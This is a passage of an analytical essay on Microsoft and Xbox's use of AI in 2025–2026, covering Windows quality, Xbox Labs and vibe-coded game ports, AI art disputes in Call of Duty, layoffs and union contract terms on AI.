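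Ash credited "agentic workflows and WinUI 3", and summed up the aim as "Getting from idea to customer value faster. Without AI slop." He was the second Microsoft leader that year, after Sharma, to adopt the critics' word "slop". Windows Central's *Windows 11's new speed test feature wasn't vibe coded* accepted Ash's distinction between AI-assisted work and slop because a person had guided the AI. That test is rather generous, since a person also guides the AI in vibe coding. A better test is whether somebody read the code. A specialist team was involved, which makes that likely, but Ash's description of its role did not specify what it checked.

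A speed test is also a favourable case because anyone can compare its results with another speed test's, and if they disagree, the user has lost only a minute. An office printer's settings are harder to check, and mistakes in them are more serious.

Users liked the speed test, at least at first. Windows Central reported a warm reception and positive discussions online, and its writer Mauro Huculak wanted more features like it. On the same day, TechRadar reported that users worried Microsoft was using AI with "woefully insufficient human oversight". People may have enjoyed the speed test and then disliked hearing how Microsoft made it, which is roughly what companies that keep quiet about AI fear. But no one seems to have complained that the speed test gives wrong results, and the worry about oversight concerns Windows as a whole.

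### Whether Windows has improved

People who blame AI for bad Windows updates usually have January 2026 in mind. On 13 January, Microsoft released an update meant to fix more than 100 security holes. The update caused many problems, including making one version of Outlook unusable for many people, and Microsoft had to issue emergency fixes on 17 and 24 January. Neowin's *I hate that Microsoft might be vibecoding Windows but it's inevitable* suggests these failures may be the main reason the debate about AI code exists. It does not show that AI caused them, and bad Windows updates were common long before AI could write them. The article also calls it unlikely that Microsoft would let AI work unchecked on the kernel, the innermost part of the system.

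TechRadar's *Microsoft is now working hard on migrating all of Windows* listed Microsoft's spring promises of better performance, lower memory use, fewer adverts and more restraint with AI, and raised the possibility that the "Microslop" affair had frightened the company into making them. In July, Microsoft's *Windows quality an update on the commitment we made in March* (2026) claimed faster startup and sign-in, more reliable face and fingerprint recognition, and more efficient memory use.

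Outside opinion was mixed in August. Windows Central's *Windows 11 is improving fast, but the road here was rough* was fairly encouraging, but Tom's Guide's *Windows 11 is broken* argued that Microsoft was fixing the wrong things. So Windows 11 had probably improved since January, though from a low starting point.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of AI. Microsoft was using AI to write code during both the bad winter and the better summer, so AI could be blamed for the problems or credited with the improvement. The company also changed its priorities in March, and a firm that makes starting times a priority will usually improve them with or without new tools. To measure AI's effect, Microsoft would have to compare how often similar changes caused faults when made with and without it. The company has the records to attempt this but has not published such a comparison.

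Counting the fixes in each update would not show whether AI is writing worse code either. *Microsoft is using AI to find Windows vulnerabilities before attackers do* (Endicott, 2026) reports that Microsoft now uses an AI system called MDASH to look for security holes in Windows, draft fixes and help test them, with people still involved. Microsoft expects its security updates to contain more fixes as a result. A longer list could therefore mean that AI is writing worse code, or that it is finding mistakes human programmers made years ago.

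## Xbox Labs, games built from prompts, and AI in porting

Asha Sharma announced Xbox Labs on 13 October, five days before Stirrup's posts, in a memo to everyone at Xbox. She described it as "a small group of game makers, engineers and scientists" who would turn emerging ideas into things that players and developers could try. She put Scott Van Vliet, the division's chief technology officer, in charge. Gematsu's *Xbox announces Xbox Labs to explore ‘emerging technologies’* (2026) reproduced the whole memo.

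### The memo and its missing word

Sharma began by describing how people online had spent the past few weeks decompiling finished games (turning a program back into code that a person can read) and rebuilding them for machines the games were never meant to run on. Windows games were running on Macs with Apple's own processors, or in web browsers. Other people were merging one game into the code of another. Sharma thought this could make games easier to get, revive old ones and turn more players into creators.

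She called these good outcomes for players even where they "challenge our existing business models". That is a notable concession from a console maker, because a game that runs in any browser gives people one less reason to buy a console. Bishop (2026) also noted in *Microsoft forms ‘Xbox Labs’ to explore game remixes* that some of the technologies run counter to how the industry has traditionally worked.

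Sharma did not use the word "AI" anywhere in the memo. She came closest when she wrote that coding had become "the first major workload for agents", because agents can write, run and test software, and that games share many of those properties. She clearly meant AI agents. Kotaku, in an article Parrish linked to, called the memo a big announcement about AI that never mentions AI.

Parreno (2026), in *XBOX CEO Asha Sharma Announces XBOX LABS*, wondered whether the announcement left out AI for a reason other than the one everybody assumed, perhaps because Labs is interested in the ports and doesn't much mind how people make them. *Xbox Launches New Initiative Inspired By Vibe Coded Nonsense* (Person, 2026) reports that an Xbox representative told GamesIndustry.biz something similar, that Labs had no strict mandate to use AI and would use it only where it was beneficial or necessary. Still,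 Sharma had used the word "AI" freely in February, when she promised to protect players from slop, but avoided it in October when announcing an initiative that AI had inspired.

By 23 October, Sharma was saying that Labs would test AI and modding ideas that could help more people play and create games, according to *Asha Sharma expands Xbox Labs for AI and gaming experiments* (Cole, 2026). Modding means altering a game that somebody else made. Stirrup's posts came between the memo and Sharma's statement, but she had reason to address AI even without them, because journalists had noticed within a day that the memo didn't mention it.

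According to the memo, as Gematsu reproduced it, people spend over 72 billion hours a year playing Xbox games. Sharma put that at about five times as long as the whole world spends coding. This is a poor comparison, because playing a game is like using a program, and people have always spent far more time using programs than writing them. Xbox's enormous audience is little evidence of how useful agents will be in making games.

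### What Labs might do

Labs may be less new than it sounded. According to Person, GamesIndustry.biz reported that Xbox had hired nobody for it and called it "a centralisation of existing initiatives". The Labs website had a box for an email address and stylised footage of familiar Microsoft games. Dean (2026), in *Xbox Labs sounds exciting, but Xbox hasn’t named a single game*, expected Mac ports, browser games and support for modders. Corden (2026), in *Microsoft formalizes "Xbox Labs" team, focused on unique tech*, added backward compatibility, the ability of a new console to run old games.

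Dean also asked how far Xbox would let players go. Copyright may largely determine the answer. One mash-up that Person mentions put Nintendo's Mario into *Elden Ring*, and Microsoft owns neither. Sharma promised that Xbox would remain a responsible steward of intellectual property, so Labs will presumably need permission before it uses another company's game, though Microsoft's own back catalogue should keep a small team busy for years. Parreno found it interesting that Sharma wanted to try recompilation at all, since other companies would have threatened to sue over it.

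Person thinks the trend is bad for Microsoft. If agents can cheaply produce any software and move it to any machine, Person argues, nobody will need Windows, which survives on countless small monopolies. The argument has some merit, but staying out would not have protected Windows, because people were already moving its games to Macs without Labs. Microsoft also sells games, and ports let it sell them to Mac owners who could not run them before. Judd (2026), in *Xbox Forms Labs Group for Vibe-Coded Game Ports*, took a kinder view, reporting a sharp rise in ported and recompiled games and asking whether Xbox was putting itself "on the right side of history".

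### How a coding agent makes a game

Stirrup was working on his weekend project in "Unreal with MCP", according to Co (2026), in *Xbox Business Manager*. Unreal Engine is Epic Games' software for building games, and many large studios use it. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for an AI model to operate other programs. Connecting the two lets an agent place objects in a scene, write the rules that govern them, start the game and take a screenshot to check the result. Unreal already handles lighting, gravity and collisions, so the agent does not have to create them.

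As a much simpler example, suppose somebody asks for a game in which a ball bounces around a walled room and gets 10% faster with every bounce.

1. The agent writes a program that repeats sixty times a second. Each time, the program moves the ball, turns it back if it is inside a wall, and draws a new picture. The ball starts at 300 pixels a second, or 5 pixels per picture, and the walls are 8 pixels thick.
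2. The agent runs the program, which stops at once because of a misspelled name. The agent reads the error message, corrects the spelling and tries again.
3. The game runs. The agent takes a few screenshots, finds a ball in a room, and reports that the game is ready.
4. The person plays for a minute, until the ball vanishes, and types "the ball sometimes disappears".
5. The agent makes the program print the ball's position in every picture. Just before it vanished, the ball was at 95, and in the next picture it was at 111. The wall runs from 100 to 108. The ball had jumped clean over it, so the program never found it inside the wall.
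6. The agent changes the rule, so that the program now asks whether the ball's path has crossed a wall since the last picture. It tests the game with a very fast ball, and the ball stays in the room.

Programmers have made this mistake for decades, and it is easy to miss in a quick test. The ball cannot pass through a wall until it moves more than 8 pixels per frame, which takes five bounces, and even then it almost always hits the wall. After twelve bounces it moves nearly 16 pixels per frame and gets through about half the time.

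The person in this example never looked at the code, so this is vibe coding. A careful agent might have found the bug unaided by letting the game run longer. Fun is the most important thing about a game, but the agent would have more trouble checking for it, because a boring game doesn't produce an error message. This is the weak point in Sharma's comparison between games and other software, since agents became good at coding partly because they can check so much of it themselves.

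### "A simple prompt"

Stirrup claimed that "you can make a game with a simple prompt", that the game could be custom and tailored, and that everything a player wants is "right there for the taking". The first claim is true if any small playable game counts. A coding agent can build something like the bouncing ball from one sentence, and much more if it has a good engine to work with.

His own game took more than a simple prompt. By his account, he spent three hours actively working on it, while also fitting in an American football match, family time and a trip to the park with his daughter. Three hours is very little for a first game, but it is much longer than typing a simple prompt takes. He was presumably looking at what the agent had made and asking for changes, as the person with the vanishing ball did.

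"Simple" and "tailored" are also in tension. A one-sentence request leaves thousands of decisions open, from the height of a jump to the colour of the sky, and the AI has to fill them in with whatever seems typical. Two people who type the same sentence therefore have no reason to expect games that suit their different tastes. A player who wants something more personal has to do a kind of design work, even if it involves no code, by describing what they want or rejecting versions until one feels right.

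Stirrup partly conceded this when he wondered what he could do with two people helping him for a year. Three people working full time for a year would put in more than 5,000 hours, well over a thousand times what he spent on his game. They might well make something good, but they would be a small independent studio, and such studios were making good games long before AI could help.

The autumn's most impressive AI projects are weaker evidence for Stirrup than they look. Parrish linked to Kotaku articles about vibe-coded browser versions of *Halo*, *The Simpsons: Hit & Run* and *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*, and about a mod that put *Skate 3* inside *Modern Warfare 2* inside *Minecraft*. These projects show that agents can handle large, unfamiliar programs. But professional teams had spent years creating the levels, characters, voices and jokes, so the projects started with games that were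 already good.

Commercial studios that have embraced AI still need many people. Parrish also linked to a report that Epic Games had forced "shocked" developers of a delayed shooter with Marvel and *Star Wars* characters into an "AI-first mode". Epic owns Unreal Engine, so it would be better placed than almost anyone to know if a simple prompt could produce such a game, and in that case the shooter would probably not be delayed.

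A finished commercial game also needs a lot of work that a prototype can skip. It has to stay interesting for hours, keep a player's saved progress intact after an update, and work in several languages. Before it can go on sale for Xbox, it must pass Microsoft's checks, which include what happens when a controller loses its connection. Agents can help with nearly all of this, but somebody still has to know that it needs doing and decide when the result is good enough to sell.

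Stirrup called his game "bad but improvable", but a game made in one weekend is too small to show how far it can be improved. Early improvements are usually easy because there is a lot to fix and little to break. As a vibe-coded game grows, its maker has to trust the agent's account of how the parts fit together, because the maker hasn't read the code. Better agents will let games grow larger, perhaps much larger, before this becomes a problem.

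### Muse and games without code

Microsoft has also worked on a different way for AI to produce a game. In February 2025 its researchers presented Muse, a model trained on recordings of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a combat game by Ninja Theory. The recordings included the pictures and the players' controller inputs, and added up to more than seven years of continuous play. Muse learned to predict the next picture from the previous few and the player's inputs, which looks like a game when a model does it quickly enough.

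A game generated by Muse has no ordinary game program underneath. Its walls are patches of pixels that tend to stop people because walls stopped people in the recordings, whereas a wall in the bouncing-ball game is a pair of numbers that the agent can look up and change. If a ball flew through a wall in the Muse game, there would be no faulty line of code to correct. The researchers would have to train the model further, or on different recordings, and see whether that helped.

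In April 2025, Microsoft let the public try a version based on the 1997 shooter *Quake II*. The images were 640 by 360 pixels, and the model could use only the last 0.9 seconds of play, so an enemy out of view for longer than that might disappear. Microsoft pointed out that players could remove enemies, or make new ones appear, by looking at the floor for a moment.

Such models improved quickly. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, could keep a scene consistent for a few minutes, so the faults of the *Quake II* demonstration are a poor guide to what is possible now. But a big role-playing game has to keep track of which doors the player has unlocked for a hundred hours. Ordinary code does this easily by saving a short list to a file.

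Stirrup's game was an ordinary one, with an engine and code that people could read. The difference also matters for old games. When Microsoft announced Muse, Phil Spencer, who then ran Xbox, suggested that a model might learn an old game from recordings and make it playable on any machine. The people whose work inspired Xbox Labs use a more exact method. They keep the original program and translate it.

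### Porting and recompilation

Stirrup's exact claim about porting is hard to establish, because Berlik paraphrased it in Polish from an Insider Gaming report and it is not among the four posts that Gilbert reproduced. In Berlik's version, tasks that used to take a porting team months can now be done in a weekend. If the paraphrase is accurate, Stirrup claimed less than that AI can port a whole game in a weekend, because a port involves many tasks.

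A studio that ports its own game normally has the source code. Its programmers replace the parts that handle the old machine's graphics, sound, controllers and online service, then make the game run fast enough in the memory available. Testers have to play the whole game, since a change to the graphics in the first level may cause a crash in the last. The company that owns the new platform then does its own checks.

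Fans usually have no source code. They have machine code, the long string of numbers that tells one particular type of processor what to do. A Nintendo 64 and a PC use different instructions, so neither can run the other's machine code directly. An emulator gets round this by imitating the old machine while the game runs. Recompilation does the translation in advance:

1. A tool reads the machine code one instruction at a time and writes an equivalent in C, a common programming language. An instruction to add 5 to the number in the processor's eighth storage slot becomes something like `r8 = r8 + 5`.
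2. An ordinary compiler turns all of that C into machine code for a PC or a Mac, or into WebAssembly, a format that browsers can run.
3. The translated game still expects the old console's graphics and sound chips, so somebody has to write substitutes that pass its requests to modern hardware.
4. People play the result, find out what is broken and repair it.

The first two steps need no AI. In May 2024 a programmer known as Wiseguy released a PC version of *The Legend of Zelda: Majora's Mask*, made with a tool that automates this translation for Nintendo 64 games. So some of the speed people now credit to AI comes from tools that human programmers had already built. AI is more useful for the later steps, where each game has its own quirks.

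Decompilation is more ambitious, because the aim is code that a person can understand and change. Volunteers took about two years to do this for *Ocarina of Time*, an earlier *Zelda* game, and finished in late 2021. The work suits agents unusually well because an agent can guess what a piece of the original code looked like, compile its guess, compare the result with the real game byte by byte, and repeat until the two match. Very few jobs in game development can be checked this exactly, so rapid progress here does not mean that agents will be equally quick at designing levels.

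*Xbox Labs Debuts To Turn Viral AI Game Decompiling Into A Feature* (Velasco, 2026) attributes Microsoft's decision to set up Labs to a surge in AI-coded recompilations. *Asha Sharma Announces Xbox Labs To Turn 'Emerging Ideas' Into New Experiences* (Gilbert, 2026) links to a Time Extension feature about a fan whose project to recompile *Beetle Adventure Racing*, a 1999 Nintendo 64 game, was overtaken by vibe coders. The fan is continuing and now hopes to produce the first "human-led" version. This is the nearest thing to a race between people and AI, and it is decent evidence that AI makes the work faster, though a comparison of two projects does not show by how much.

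Experienced porters doubt the quality. GamesRadar+ reported in a headline that the developers of PC ports of *Zelda* and *Banjo* games had criticised a vibe-coded recompilation of *Banjo-Tooie*. Few people are better qualified to judge, although they may resent a rival version that took less effort. *Banjo-Tooie* belongs to Rare, a Microsoft studio, so Xbox Labs could make an official port and publish how long it took.

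Kotaku, which is generally critical of AI, reported that the browser versions of *Halo*, *Hit & Run* and *Vice City* "seem to work perfectly". But many of the worst faults in a port take hours of play to appear, such as a saved game that will not load or a late mission that nobody can finish. Testing a claim like Stirrup's would require playing each game to the end and listing its faults.

They would also need to know what the work started from. Fans had reverse engineered *Vice City* by hand by early 2021, and Take-Two, which owns the game, sued them later that year. Anybody who builds a browser version on their code reuses a great deal of human work. If the AI's share then takes a weekend, it would be misleading to compare that weekend with the months a team might need if it started from nothing.

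The broadest reading of Stirrup's claim also has an arithmetical problem. If a commercial port takes six months (about 180 days) and coding takes 80% of that time, testing and approvals would take 36 days even if AI reduced the coding time to zero. To finish in a weekend, the company would have to do those 18 times faster too. AI can test games, so some of this time will shrink, but the porting team doesn't control the platform owner's checks.

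Stirrup was probably right that some porting tasks which once took months now take days. One person with an agent could also plausibly get certain old games running on a new machine over a weekend, especially if good tools already exist for the original console. This is much less plausible for a port that Xbox could sell.

Players who download unofficial versions take a risk as well. On 19 October the Polish site that published Berlik's article reported serious security concerns about a new AI launcher that combined *Elden Ring* with *Minecraft*. A program like this may run on the computer that holds a player's passwords, and a maker who never read the code can't promise that it is safe. Browser ports are less dangerous because a browser keeps web pages away from most of the computer. Xbox would be responsible for anything Labs released, so its engineers would first need to read any code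 an agent had written.

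## Earlier disputes over AI at Xbox

Players had been accusing Xbox of using AI for almost three years before Stirrup wrote that it did. They appear to have usually been right, but Xbox rarely confirmed it.

### The ID@Xbox winter picture

On 27 December 2023, ID@Xbox, the Xbox programme that helps independent developers release their games, asked its X followers to name their favourite indie games of the year. The post included a picture of children sledding down a snowy hill beneath a giant green Xbox logo. TweakTown's *Xbox in hot water for Tweeting AI-generated art to 100,000 people* gave the audience as over 100,000.

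Kotaku Australia (2023) reported that some of the children in the picture were steering their sleds with cranks attached to nothing, one child seemed to have a moustache, and a man playing a handheld console had teeth where his upper lip should have been. Viewers quoted in Video Games Chronicle's *Xbox allegedly used AI art for indie games promotion* also noticed stray black lines and an inaccurate Xbox logo. A hurried illustrator might draw a face badly but would be unlikely to leave a crank unconnected to its sled. Image generators routinely made such mistakes in 2023, so AI almost certainly produced the picture.

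Many of the complaints came from the people ID@Xbox exists to help. McEvoy's *Xbox accused of using AI art to promote indie games* quotes Rami Ismail, a consultant to independent developers, who could not believe that the team had spent years building trust and then posted "horrifying AI art to pinch just a few dollars". Creative Bloq reproduced a reply to the account from someone who had worked on one of that year's indie releases for Xbox. The person wrote that most such developers were struggling to make a living and that Xbox couldn't be bothered to pay one illustrator.

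ID@Xbox deleted the post overnight without explanation, and Microsoft did not immediately answer Kotaku's questions. TweakTown guessed that a social media manager had used Bing's image generator without considering how the result would look. If so, the picture is evidence of one person's shortcut rather than a policy. It was also only an advertisement, which nobody had paid for.

### AI art in *Call of Duty*

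Microsoft has owned *Call of Duty*, a series of military shooters, since October 2023. The games cost about $70, and Activision also sells cosmetic items for them.

WIRED reported in July 2024 that, by the end of 2023, Activision was selling an AI-generated costume in *Modern Warfare 3* as part of a bundle called Yokai's Wraith. A former Activision employee told WIRED that the company had promised to use generative AI only for concept art and other material that would stay out of the finished games. GamesRadar+'s *Activision Blizzard is reportedly already making games with AI* summarised the investigation, and Pure Xbox's *Report Claims Call Of Duty Has Sold AI Generated Content* (2024) noted that the *Call of Duty* teams had not confirmed the claim about the costume.

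Players found their own evidence of AI use that December, when an update to *Black Ops 6* added a loading screen showing a zombie Santa Claus with six fingers on one hand. Windows Central's *Activision is forced to confirm the use of AI* also mentions suspect holiday greetings posted by two of the series' studios, Infinity Ward and Treyarch, and Activision job adverts for people with generative AI skills.

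Activision added an AI disclosure to the game's Steam page on 27 January 2025. It seems to have gone unnoticed for about a month, until SteamDB, a site that tracks changes to Steam's listings, let visitors filter for games that disclose AI use. *Call of Duty* topped the list, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Call of Duty’s Steam page confirms generative AI use*. Steam had required such disclosures since January 2024, and *Black Ops 6* had been on sale for three months without one.

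The whole notice reads: "Our team uses generative AI tools to help develop some in game assets." "In game assets" means content that players see or hear, so Activision cannot have meant only email or code. In that respect, Activision admitted more than Stirrup is known to have admitted in writing about Xbox.

The notice gives buyers few other details. "Some" could mean two pictures or two thousand. "Help develop" could describe an artist who generates rough ideas and then paints the final picture by hand, or one who pastes in whatever the generator produces. The notice does not identify any assets, so buyers cannot tell from it whether AI drew the Santa. It also gives no information on whether Activision employed fewer artists as a result.

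*Black Ops 7* came out on 14 November 2025 with the same sentence on its Steam page, and players immediately began complaining. They objected mostly to its calling cards, decorative banners that players earn and display on their profiles. Some imitated the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, which had been popular with users of OpenAI's image generator since March. Gonzalez (2025) listed posters and reward icons as also suspected of being AI-generated. A US congressman objected too.

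When PC Gamer asked whether AI had made the calling cards in *Call of Duty*, Activision replied that it used "a variety of digital tools, including AI tools", to support its teams, and that talented individuals still led the creative process. The statement did not answer the question. PC Gamer's writer assumed that AI probably had made the cards. This is a sensible guess given the notice on Steam, but a person could also have imitated Studio Ghibli's style.

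Earlier that year Miles Leslie, an associate creative director at Treyarch, had told IGN that the company had been very clear about its use of AI. According to PCGamesN's *Activision confirms Black Ops 7 uses gen-AI tools for assets*, he said that the tools did not replace the team members who were "doing the final touches". If that applied to the zombie Santa, someone finished and approved the picture despite its six fingers. Human review depends on the reviewer's time and attention, and a loading screen in a seasonal update may not get much of either.

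Activision used the same notice for the latest instalment, *Modern Warfare 4*. Tech4Gamers' *Modern Warfare 4 Disclosure Confirms Generative AI Content Returns In 2026* (2026) reported that it was on the game's Steam page by the end of May 2026, with no further detail. *Call of Duty Modern Warfare 4 confirms generative AI content through Steam* (Mahaksh, 2026) gave the release date as 23 October. Stirrup therefore accused the industry of pretending in the same week that Microsoft was due to release one of its biggest games of the year.

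On 18 August, the *Call of Duty* X account promoted an appearance at Gamescom, a large games fair in Germany, with a picture of a soldier walking towards the camera. Players noticed that his gun was warped and suspected that AI had made the picture. 3DM's *《使命召唤：现代战争4》官方误发内部图！玩家质疑AI生成怒喷* (2026) reports that the *Call of Duty* team deleted it and explained that it was a placeholder from a marketing style guide, meant to be replaced before release, which someone had posted by mistake. The explanation did not address whether AI had made it. If AI did, the post accidentally revealed the kind of internal use to which Activision had reportedly promised to limit itself.

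A warped gun is an older kind of sign that an image was made with AI. PCGamesN observed in November 2025 that mistakes as obvious as a sixth finger were becoming harder to find, and critics of the calling cards had to rely more on style. As image generators improve, players will miss more AI art and probably accuse more human artists of using AI. They will have to depend on what the publisher tells them, and a notice that doesn't name the AI-generated assets is little help.

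### Matt Turnbull's advice

The dispute over Matt Turnbull concerned his advice to laid-off workers, not the contents of a game. Turnbull was an executive producer at Xbox Game Studios Publishing who had worked on *State of Decay 2* and *Forza Motorsport*. On 2 July 2025, Microsoft began laying off thousands of people, many of them game developers. By the following evening, Pacific time, a screenshot of Turnbull's advice to them was circulating on Bluesky.

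Turnbull wrote on LinkedIn that he had been experimenting with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot to "help reduce the emotional and cognitive load that comes with job loss". Aftermath's *Xbox Producer Recommends Laid Off Workers Should Use AI* preserved the full text. He suggested asking a chatbot to act as a career coach and draw up a 30-day plan, to write three versions of a CV, and to draft messages to old colleagues. He also included a prompt, under the heading "Emotional Clarity & Confidence", for help with impostor syndrome, the feeling of being a fraud despite one's achievements.

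Turnbull acknowledged that AI tools provoke strong feelings and wrote that none could replace a person's own voice or experience. Eric Smith, a producer at ZeniMax Online who had just lost his job, told him to "read the room". Paul Murphy, a game designer, thought Turnbull was trying to help but should assume that people Xbox had once hired could write their own CVs, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Xbox producer criticised for suggesting laid-off devs should use AI* (2025).

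Turnbull deleted the post, and Microsoft does not appear to have commented on it. Much of the advice was ordinary. Many people use chatbots to tidy up a CV, and a careers adviser could have posted the same list without much fuss. But the post was easy to read as an advertisement because Turnbull was a manager at the company that had just dismissed the people he was advising, and that company sells Copilot. Many readers also believed that Microsoft had cut the jobs to pay for AI.

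Less than two weeks later, Aftermath found another Xbox employee using what it called AI slop to advertise job openings. People were mostly angry about the lack of tact and AI's possible part in the layoffs. Neither man had admitted to putting AI in a game.

### The scale of the job cuts

The July 2025 round of layoffs was Microsoft's largest in more than two years. The company said it would affect about 4% of the workforce it had a year earlier, or roughly 9,100 people, according to O'Brien (2025), in *Xbox CEO says latest job cuts ‘follow Microsoft’s lead in removing layers’*. Microsoft had already begun cutting about 6,000 jobs in May. Not all of the 9,100 losses were in gaming, but the company did not publish a figure for Xbox in July. Gameranx, relaying Bloomberg, reported that King would lose about 200 people, or a tenth of its staff. Xbox also closed The Initiative and cancelled the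 studio's *Perfect Dark* reboot, Rare's *Everwild* and an unannounced project at ZeniMax Online.

*Xbox’s CEO on 3,200 layoffs, four studios cut, and her blunt warning* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the July 2026 cuts at Xbox affected 3,200 people. Half were to leave at once, as part of 4,800 cuts across Microsoft, and the rest over the following year. Later in 2026, The Information's *Xbox to Cut Hundreds of Jobs, Consolidate Game Studios* reported, citing one person briefed on the plans, that Xbox would lay off hundreds more people within the week and merge several studios. These layoffs were presumably part of the second half of the July cuts, not additional to them.

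AI could have contributed to these cuts by doing work that people at Xbox used to do, or by costing Microsoft so much that it looked for savings elsewhere. In the second case, a laid-off developer's work might stop rather than be done by AI.

### Replacement by AI

The best evidence of AI replacing workers comes from King. In May 2025 Todd Green, who runs the *Candy Crush* franchise, openly described how his designers used AI. *Candy Crush Saga* had more than 18,700 levels, and AI drafted new ones and reworked old ones for designers to finish. *Candy Crush is using AI to help solve puzzles* (Parvini, 2025) reported that this might let the team improve thousands of levels a week instead of several hundred. Green said that King was not using AI to replace workers.

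Two months later, Mobilegamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools* quoted anonymous employees who said the opposite. One claimed that King had cut most of its level design team after those designers had spent months building tools to make levels faster, and that it was removing copywriters for a similar reason. Managers told staff that the cuts were meant to reduce layers of management and make teams less specialised. Neither King nor Microsoft answered the site's request for comment.

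The employees were anonymous and had reason to be bitter, but they knew the tools because they had built some of them. Green's numbers make their account believable. If a team can improve several times as many levels a week, its employer can have far more levels or employ far fewer designers. Green had emphasised having more levels in May, but the staff say that King chose to have fewer designers in July.

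Still, AI can't account for all of the cuts at King. The company also planned to remove about half of the London team behind *Farm Heroes Saga*, including some of its leaders, along with middle managers elsewhere. Even if AI replaced all 200 people, they would be only about 2% of Microsoft's cuts that month.

A source in WIRED's investigation made a similar claim about Activision. The source said that many 2D artists were gone after Microsoft's gaming division cut almost 2,000 jobs in early 2024, and that Activision forced the remaining concept artists to use AI. If this is accurate, AI helped a smaller team handle the work, whether or not it was the reason for the cuts. The claim also seems to conflict with Matt Booty's assurance in 2026 that no directives on AI were coming down, though the policy could have changed in two years, or Activision's managers could have set their own.

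The evidence that AI has replaced programmers is mostly circumstantial. Satya Nadella said in 2025 that software wrote perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in some Microsoft projects. Microsoft said that year's cuts were meant to reduce management, but most of the nearly 2,000 people it laid off around its headquarters in May worked in software engineering or product management. O'Brien reported that this had added to worries about Microsoft's own coding tools. The layoff figures don't show that the tools had taken over those people's work, and they aren't specific to Xbox.

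The cancelled games suggest that Xbox was not replacing staff with AI. If AI had taken over the work on *Everwild*, Rare would still be making the game. Closing The Initiative and parting with whole studios in 2026 also suggest that Xbox wants to pay for fewer games, rather than that it has found a way to make the same number more cheaply.

### Spending on AI

Microsoft's $80 billion AI investment covered data centres, chips and other infrastructure for the financial year that ended two days before the July 2025 layoffs. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told O'Brien that Microsoft was focusing on AI and cloud computing and "really looking to cut costs around Xbox". A year later, Axios' *Microsoft overhauls Xbox amid broader cuts* (2026) also placed the Xbox cuts in the context of the company's shift to AI.

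This explanation fits the cuts better than replacement does, since it can account for closed studios and cancelled games. But it rests on outside interpretation, and Microsoft did not need the developers' salaries to pay for its data centres. PC Gamer pointed out that the company's operating income was over $109 billion in the 2024 financial year. If each of the 9,100 jobs cost $200,000 a year, cutting them all would save about $1.8 billion, a little over 2% of the AI budget, so the savings could hardly have funded the AI spending. More plausibly, the spending made Microsoft less patient with businesses that earned little, and keener to show investors that it was controlling its other costs.

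Xbox executives had plenty of reason for impatience apart from AI. In her July 2026 memo, quoted in Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026), Asha Sharma put Xbox's profit margins at "3-10x lower" than those of comparable businesses. If a rival kept $30 of every $100 in sales, Xbox would keep between $3 and $10. She also blamed a "hardware crisis". AI companies' demand for memory is one cause of that crisis, so AI probably contributed to the 2026 cuts by making consoles more expensive, rather than by taking over game development work.

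On this evidence, AI replaced some people at King and perhaps some artists at Activision. The shift in spending probably led to more job losses across Xbox, though nobody outside Microsoft can say how many jobs would have survived without it.

### Whether Xbox was pretending

Xbox did not hide its use of AI. In November 2023, a month before the ID@Xbox picture, it announced a deal with the AI company Inworld to build tools that would help developers write dialogue, stories and quests. Video Games Chronicle reported that Xbox's finance chief, Tim Stuart, then told an investment conference that studios spent "millions and millions of dollars" on scripts and translation, and that AI could do all of that work. He also looked forward to a million AI bots testing a level of *Minecraft*. King explained its use of AI in level design to the Associated Press, and Activision's AI notice had been on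 Steam for 21 months when Stirrup posted.

Xbox was much less forthcoming with customers who questioned particular images than Stuart was with investors, who welcome lower costs. Neither ID@Xbox nor Activision ever publicly confirmed that AI made the sledding children, the zombie Santa, the calling cards or the soldier with the warped gun. They responded to players with a deletion, a vague sentence on Steam, or a statement about talented individuals. Stirrup would have had a better case if he had accused his employer of refusing to say where it used AI. But his own posts didn't say where either, and "We're using AI" is even vaguer than Activision's notice.

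His claim about "hundreds at Xbox" was about individual employees, and a company's public admissions don't show what its staff tell one another. Turnbull's experience would have given them a reason to keep quiet. He had admitted only to private experiments with chatbots, and strangers mocked him, although his timing provoked them as much as the AI did.

People may have reasons other than embarrassment for not saying that they use AI. If WIRED's source was right, managers at Activision made some artists use it. Stirrup wanted his colleagues to be able to talk openly about using AI, but some of them may have wanted the option not to use it.

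## What Microsoft's game workers can bargain over and say in public

Some of Microsoft's game workers have contracts that require the company to negotiate when AI affects their jobs. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a large American union, represented more than 3,500 Microsoft employees by June 2026, according to GamesBeat's *CWA-represented workers at Xbox criticize Microsoft management and pending layoffs*. Its contracts do not ban AI, and they probably didn't help Stirrup, who worked on the business side of Xbox. Nothing suggests that the union represented him.

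### AI terms at ZeniMax and Blizzard

ZeniMax's quality assurance staff, who test games for Bethesda and its sister studios, reached a tentative agreement on AI before they had a full contract, according to CWA. Much of its wording reappears in Article 15 of the full contract, CWA's *Agreement Between ZeniMax Media Inc. (Quality Assurance) and Communications Workers of America* (2025), which runs until 30 April 2028.

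Most of Article 15 states principles. AI systems must be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. Few people would object to these, but an arbitrator would have trouble deciding whether, for example, a bug-finding tool was inclusive enough. The last sentence is the useful part. It requires ZeniMax to notify the union when AI "or any other automation tools" may affect the testers' work and, if the union asks, to "bargain the impacts". Including other tools stops managers from avoiding the duty by arguing that a piece of software isn't AI.

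The union can negotiate over how a tool affects the testers, but not over whether ZeniMax adopts it. Article 2 leaves the "methods, processes, and means of performing the work" to management and says the company generally has no duty to bargain over such decisions.

Blizzard's contract covers far more kinds of work than the three earlier contracts at Microsoft's studios, which were for testers. It also covers artists and writers, whose work players most want to protect from AI. Nearly 1,900 people, including the *World of Warcraft*, *Overwatch* and *Diablo* teams, ratified it in September 2026, a month before Stirrup's posts.

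*Blizzard Workers Ratify Union Contract With Microsoft* (Valentine, 2026) quotes the contract's article on AI. Both sides accept that AI tools may be useful in making games, and that "AI-assisted workflows remain subject to appropriate human control and review". If a new AI tool would materially affect union employees' work, Blizzard must bargain over the impacts before introducing it.

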